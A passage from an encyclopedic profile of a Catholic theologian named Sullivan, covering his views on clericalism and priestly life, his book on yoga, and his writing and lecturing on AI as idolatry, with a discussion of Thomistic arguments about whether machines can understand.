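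When Sammons asks about clericalism, Sullivan looks for the opposite vice, a method that goes back to Aristotle. He defines clericalism as priests wrongly elevating themselves or using spiritual power for worldly advantage. He calls the opposite egalitarianism, the pretence that everyone is equal and has the same vocation and the same graces. He cites St. Paul's comparison of the Church to a body, in which not every member is an eye or a hand, and the biblical story of Korah, who led a revolt against Moses and Aaron, whom he accused of setting themselves above the people. In Sullivan's retelling, Moses answers that God called him and that he hadn't asked for it.

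This works well against the idea that ordination is a reward or a rank, a mistake that priests and their critics can both make. But Sullivan's definition of egalitarianism doesn't separate equality of dignity from equality of role. The Second Vatican Council taught that the faithful share a true equality of dignity, even though their roles differ. The story of Korah also won't persuade a Catholic who thinks women should be priests, an example Sammons had raised, because such a person can agree that God calls people to the priesthood and still disagree about whom God calls.

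Sullivan also retells a story in which St. Francis says he would kiss the hands of a priest who was having a secret affair, because the priest acts in the person of Christ. The point is that the sacraments don't depend on the priest's virtue. Still, such deference has sometimes protected bad priests. Sullivan partly guards against that by saying that some clergy are scoundrels who deserve rebuke, and by advising lay people with a complaint to speak to the priest privately, then bring witnesses, then go to the Church. Sammons had already set abuse apart as something to report immediately.

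In the interview, Sullivan describes loneliness as a major difficulty for diocesan priests, because falling numbers leave many of them living alone. Another is overwork, which can crowd out prayer even when the work is good. He thinks a new pastor should stop liturgical abuses at once, whoever objects, but make other improvements gradually, because parishioners may otherwise leave. He advises preachers to choose one topic and go into it deeply. He allows five to seven minutes for a weekday homily and 15 to 20 on a Sunday, provided it's good.

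His lectures are usually more academic. He spoke at a conference on the soul and neuroscience on 1 December 2018 and lectured on secularism at Trinity College Dublin in February 2024. He has also lectured on artificial intelligence at Maynooth, in Ireland.

### Yoga

Sullivan has been writing about yoga for more than a decade. *Yoga gods Divine Manifestations?* (Sullivan, 2014), the third part of a series for a Catholic website, sets out four views of the Hindu gods connected with yoga: that they are fables, that they are real and good, that they are real and evil, or that they exist only as manifestations of a single supreme reality. He devotes the article to the last view.

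This interest led to Sullivan's *Yoga: A Theological Investigation* (2026), from the Catholic University of America Press. There is no confirmation that the book has gone on sale. One bookseller listed it as forthcoming on 28 August 2026, but a catalogue that carries the press's books lists it, without explanation, as "no longer available from this publisher at this time".

The publisher's description outlines the argument but does not give its conclusion. Sullivan asks whether Christians can practise yoga without betraying or diluting their faith, or whether it might be as neutral as baseball. He first chooses a method of definition, then asks whether yoga is a branch of Hinduism or a philosophy. He defines it by Aristotle's four causes: what it consists of, what makes it the kind of thing it is, what produces it and what it is for. He then interprets the postures using theories of signs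 from Augustine and John of St. Thomas, a seventeenth-century Dominican. Finally, he considers how far a person's intention changes the practice and whether the postures always have spiritual effects.

The answer could depend heavily on the theory of signs. Augustine distinguished natural signs, such as smoke indicating fire, from signs people give one another, such as words. If a yoga posture means something only by convention, the same stretch could be worship in a temple and exercise in a gym. If its meaning or purpose belongs to the posture itself, a good intention won't make it neutral. Sullivan's theory of habit complicates this, because he holds that people acquire some dispositions without choosing them. On that view, someone who goes to a class only for her back might also acquire dispositions she didn't intend.

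He closes the book with two precedents. The first is Roberto de Nobili, an Italian Jesuit who dressed and ate like a Hindu holy man and let his converts keep customs such as the sacred thread, arguing that these were marks of social rank and not acts of worship. (The publisher puts him in sixteenth-century India, but he arrived in 1605.) The second is St. Dominic, who prayed with bows, prostrations and outstretched arms. De Nobili's example suggests that Christians can sometimes separate a custom from the religion around it. Dominic's might suggest that Catholics who want to pray with the body don't need to borrow a custom, since they already have a tradition to draw on.

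## Writing and lecturing on artificial intelligence

Sullivan's known work on artificial intelligence consists of a 2020 journal article and a 2026 lecture. The article, *Artificial Intelligence, Idolatry, and Human Manipulation*, takes up about 26 pages of *Angelicum*, the university's journal. It discusses idolatry, which means giving a created thing the worship or trust owed to God. The article comes from a seminar on AI and Christian anthropology that the philosophy faculty held on 29 March 2019 with OPTIC, a research network. Other contributors to the seminar wrote about computer consciousness and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2019) reported that the Dominicans created OPTIC in 2012 to help ensure that new technologies respect human dignity, and that it tries to build relationships with technology leaders through off-the-record conferences and hackathons.

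### Idols and machines

The article's abstract outlines the argument. Sullivan starts with the ancient Egyptian ritual of opening the mouth, in which priests touched a statue's lips with tools, such as a carpenter's adze, so that the god could breathe, eat and speak through it. He also discusses statues that seemed to act by themselves. Egyptians consulted some gods by carrying their images in procession, asking them questions and reading the answer from how the image moved. The priests who carried it obviously had some influence over the answer.

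Sullivan identifies three motives for worshipping idols: putting a creature in the Creator's place, greed, and the desire for control. People who brought offerings to a statue usually wanted something in return. According to *The Image and the Idol* in Church Life Journal, the Babylonians sacrificed to their idols to get storms for the harvest and victories that would bring peace.

He then finds parallel motives in AI and robotics, and examples are easy to find. Companies hope to make enormous sums from AI, and employers and governments can use it to watch people. One example of putting a creature in the Creator's place is the church that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, set up in the 2010s to worship a godhead based on AI. Few people go that far, but *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence, points out that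 some hope AI will one day surpass the human mind or greatly lengthen human life.

Sullivan also uses the phrase "electronic God" from Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American historian and critic of technology. Mumford thought the pharaohs built the first great machine out of people, the workers who raised the pyramids for a king they believed divine. He feared that computers would let modern states do something similar and also watch everyone.

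Sullivan proposes right relationships, self-gift and responsibility as the remedy. "Self-gift" is a common term in Catholic moral theology and recalls the Second Vatican Council's teaching that people find themselves only by sincerely giving themselves. Self-gift answers the diagnosis fairly directly, because someone who wants only profit or control from other people isn't giving them anything. The remedy is less help with particular decisions, such as whether a hospital should use software to read X-rays and who will answer for its mistakes.

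### Does the comparison work?

Sullivan's argument has aged well in one respect. He published it more than two years before ChatGPT made chatbots popular, but it concerns the motives of the people who make and use machines, so it doesn't depend on what the machines can do. A very capable computer can be an idol just as a block of stone can, so the argument also holds up against the obvious objection that the statues only seemed to act, whereas AI systems really do write software and answer questions.

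But a shared motive doesn't show that a tool is an idol. Farmers dig irrigation channels to control the harvest, and many hope to get rich. St. Paul calls greed idolatry, but Aquinas explains this as a likeness between two different sins. The greedy man and the idolater both submit to a created thing, but the greedy man wants to use it, not worship it. By that standard, a company that builds AI purely for money is guilty of greed and perhaps nothing else.

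The case for real idolatry therefore has to rest on putting a creature in the Creator's place, which describes idolatry more than it gives a motive for it. This is hard to recognize in someone who hasn't built a church. Church Life Journal's essay offers a useful criterion: a tool becomes an idol when people proudly cling to it in place of reality and deny whatever it can't capture or control. Its example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who was blind to everything that money couldn't buy. Jordan Wales's *Insight, Idolatry, and AI* (2025) similarly warns that decisions made with AI in medicine and criminal justice can reduce dealings with people to "idolatrous control". A judge who treats a computer's risk score as one piece of evidence is using a tool, but she comes much closer to what worries Sullivan if she stops listening to the defendant because she thinks the score already shows what he is.

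Sullivan's work on habit could help explain the judge's reliance on the score, although the article's abstract doesn't mention that work. She may have come to trust the score above everything else without ever deciding to, by following it several hundred times until she was no longer used to weighing a case herself. *Technology and Our Relationship with God* describes the same reversal on a larger scale. Technology begins as an attempt to put human beings in charge and make reliance on God unnecessary, but with AI it increasingly controls them.

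The Vatican's note warns of idolatry too, in paragraphs 104 and 105. It says that as society loses touch with the transcendent, some people turn to AI for meaning or fulfilment, which only communion with God can truly give them. It describes putting something made by humans in God's place as idolatry. The note adds that AI may prove "more seductive than traditional idols" because it at least seems to speak, while the idols in the psalm have mouths but do not speak. The National Catholic Reporter adds to this point that AI can chat around the clock.

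Nothing suggests that Sullivan's article influenced the note, and both could draw on a very old biblical theme. They also explain the temptation differently. Greed and control motivate people who want power over something, whereas the note describes people who feel a lack. A lonely man who confides in a chatbot isn't trying to get rich or control anyone. Aquinas's account of how idolatry began fits him rather better than Sullivan's three motives do. Aquinas thought that people naturally enjoy likenesses, so when they saw skilfully made images of human beings, some began to worship them.

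According to the note, people who worship AI are ultimately worshipping humanity itself, which becomes "enslaved to its own work". An essay from Missio Dei calls this perhaps the note's most consequential lesson. It plausibly describes a company that admires its own product, but it is harder to apply to the lonely man, who probably doesn't think of the chatbot as humanity's achievement.

### The Maynooth lecture

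Sullivan lectured on the subject again on 11 April 2026 at "Being Human in the Age of AI", a one-day symposium in Maynooth. The Irish student chapters of the Thomistic Institute organised it for students and the public. The university's events page, MU Life's *Thomistic Institute*, lists three lectures, with Sullivan's last. Robert McNamara gave the first, "I Compute, Therefore I Am", on what is distinctively human.

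The institute released the recording on 28 July with a one-sentence summary. According to the summary, Sullivan argues that AI may imitate personhood and judgement but can't replace the human capacity for truth, freedom and communion with God. The keywords include "golem" (in Jewish legend, a clay figure brought to life), "flatterer" and "imago Dei" (the doctrine that God made human beings in his image), but they don't show how he used these ideas.

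Sullivan doesn't seem to have spoken publicly about whether AI could cause human extinction, about alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend) or about how governments should regulate AI. Mahon McCann, not Sullivan, gave the Maynooth talk called "The AI Apocalypse Already Happened". Sullivan's 2020 call for responsibility could support many policies, and he doesn't appear to have endorsed any of them. Pope Leo XIV has been more specific. According to The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* favours open intellectual property structures so that a few very rich people don't hold most of the power over AI. He also calls it idolatry to see AI as replacing God.

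### Can a machine understand?

Communion with God is the easiest to defend of the capacities in the lecture summary, because a machine can't love God on someone else's behalf. The case for freedom depends on the account of free choice that Sullivan defended in 2019. The capacity for truth is harder to defend, because a machine that reliably finds truths looks like a serious rival to humans.

The strongest objection to Sullivan is that understanding may just be a matter of what a system can do. Nobody can look directly into another mind, so a teacher decides that a student understands fractions because she can solve new problems, explain her steps and find the mistake in someone else's work. If a machine can do all this, it seems arbitrary to deny that it understands, unless there is a good account of what is missing. The British mathematician Alan Turing took a similar approach in 1950, when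 he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether people could tell a machine's answers from a human's.

The Vatican's note makes two objections to that test. The first is that it covers only certain intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion, creativity, and moral and religious sense, which a broader test could include. The second, which is the real point of disagreement, is that the test ignores how the machine produces its answers. Matthieu Raffray raises this objection in *Saint Thomas d'Aquin contre les robots* (2019), a paper from the same seminar as Sullivan's article. He asks whether something built from lifeless parts could have intelligence in the proper sense, or whether "artificial intelligence" is only a metaphor.

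Thomists usually answer that machines lack abstraction. A triangle drawn on a blackboard has a particular size and slightly crooked sides, but a student who understands what a triangle is has grasped something true of every triangle. Aquinas argued that bodily organs take in only particular things, so the intellect, which grasps universal natures, can't be a bodily organ. On this view, a machine can't have an intellect because it is entirely material. Lazzari argues in *Does AI Have a Soul?* (2025), drawing on Thomistic philosophy and computational neuroscience, that AI lacks both abstraction and intentionality, the capacity of thought to be about something.

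The American philosopher James Ross sharpened this kind of argument in 1992. Everything a calculator will ever do fits the rule of addition, but it also fits countless other rules that give different answers for numbers too large for the calculator to handle. Nothing in its physical workings determines which rule it is following. Ross held that a person who adds is definitely following the rule of addition, so he concluded that thinking can't be a wholly physical process.

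This is a better reply than insisting that machines are machines. But human behaviour and the brain are also finite, so they seem to leave the rule equally undetermined. Ross would accept this about the brain, since he argues that thought is more than brain activity. His case depends on our certainty that we add and don't do something slightly different, and a critic can reasonably ask how much that certainty proves.

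Wales (2025), in *Thomistic Perspectives on True Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Augustine and emphasises interior experience as well as intentionality. People who doubt that the intellect is immaterial may find this more persuasive, but there is no agreed way to test a machine for experience.

AI now proves major theorems, including some that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so it is very hard to maintain that it only repeats what people have already written. *An Image of an Image (of God)* (Kambo, 2026) compares AI to a mirror that reflects patterns without understanding them, but a mirror could not solve problems that people had failed to solve.

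Such proofs still don't refute the Thomistic claim. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, reliably distinguishes valid proofs from faulty ones, yet hardly anyone thinks it understands mathematics. So correct output isn't enough to establish understanding. But finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and Thomists need to explain how a system without insight can choose so well among so many possible steps. They might begin with a distinction that the Vatican's note takes from Aquinas, between *ratio*, which reasons from one point to the next, and *intellectus*, the direct grasp of truth that reasoning starts from. They could grant that machines do much of what *ratio* does but deny that they have any *intellectus*.

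But if no performance could ever count against the claim, its defenders can't cite poor performance in its favour and have to rely on the argument about abstraction alone. The Vatican's note is not entirely consistent about this. It says flatly that AI can't think, but also that AI can't "currently" replicate moral discernment, which sounds like a prediction that could turn out wrong.

Whether Sullivan's claim holds also depends on what "replace" means in the summary of his lecture. If AI finds proofs that mathematicians can't, it can replace them in producing results, whatever happens inside it, but not in understanding those results, because nobody can understand a proof for someone else. This is probably the most defensible version of Sullivan's claim. But a human colleague can't understand a proof for a mathematician either, so this version doesn't show that AI understands nothing.
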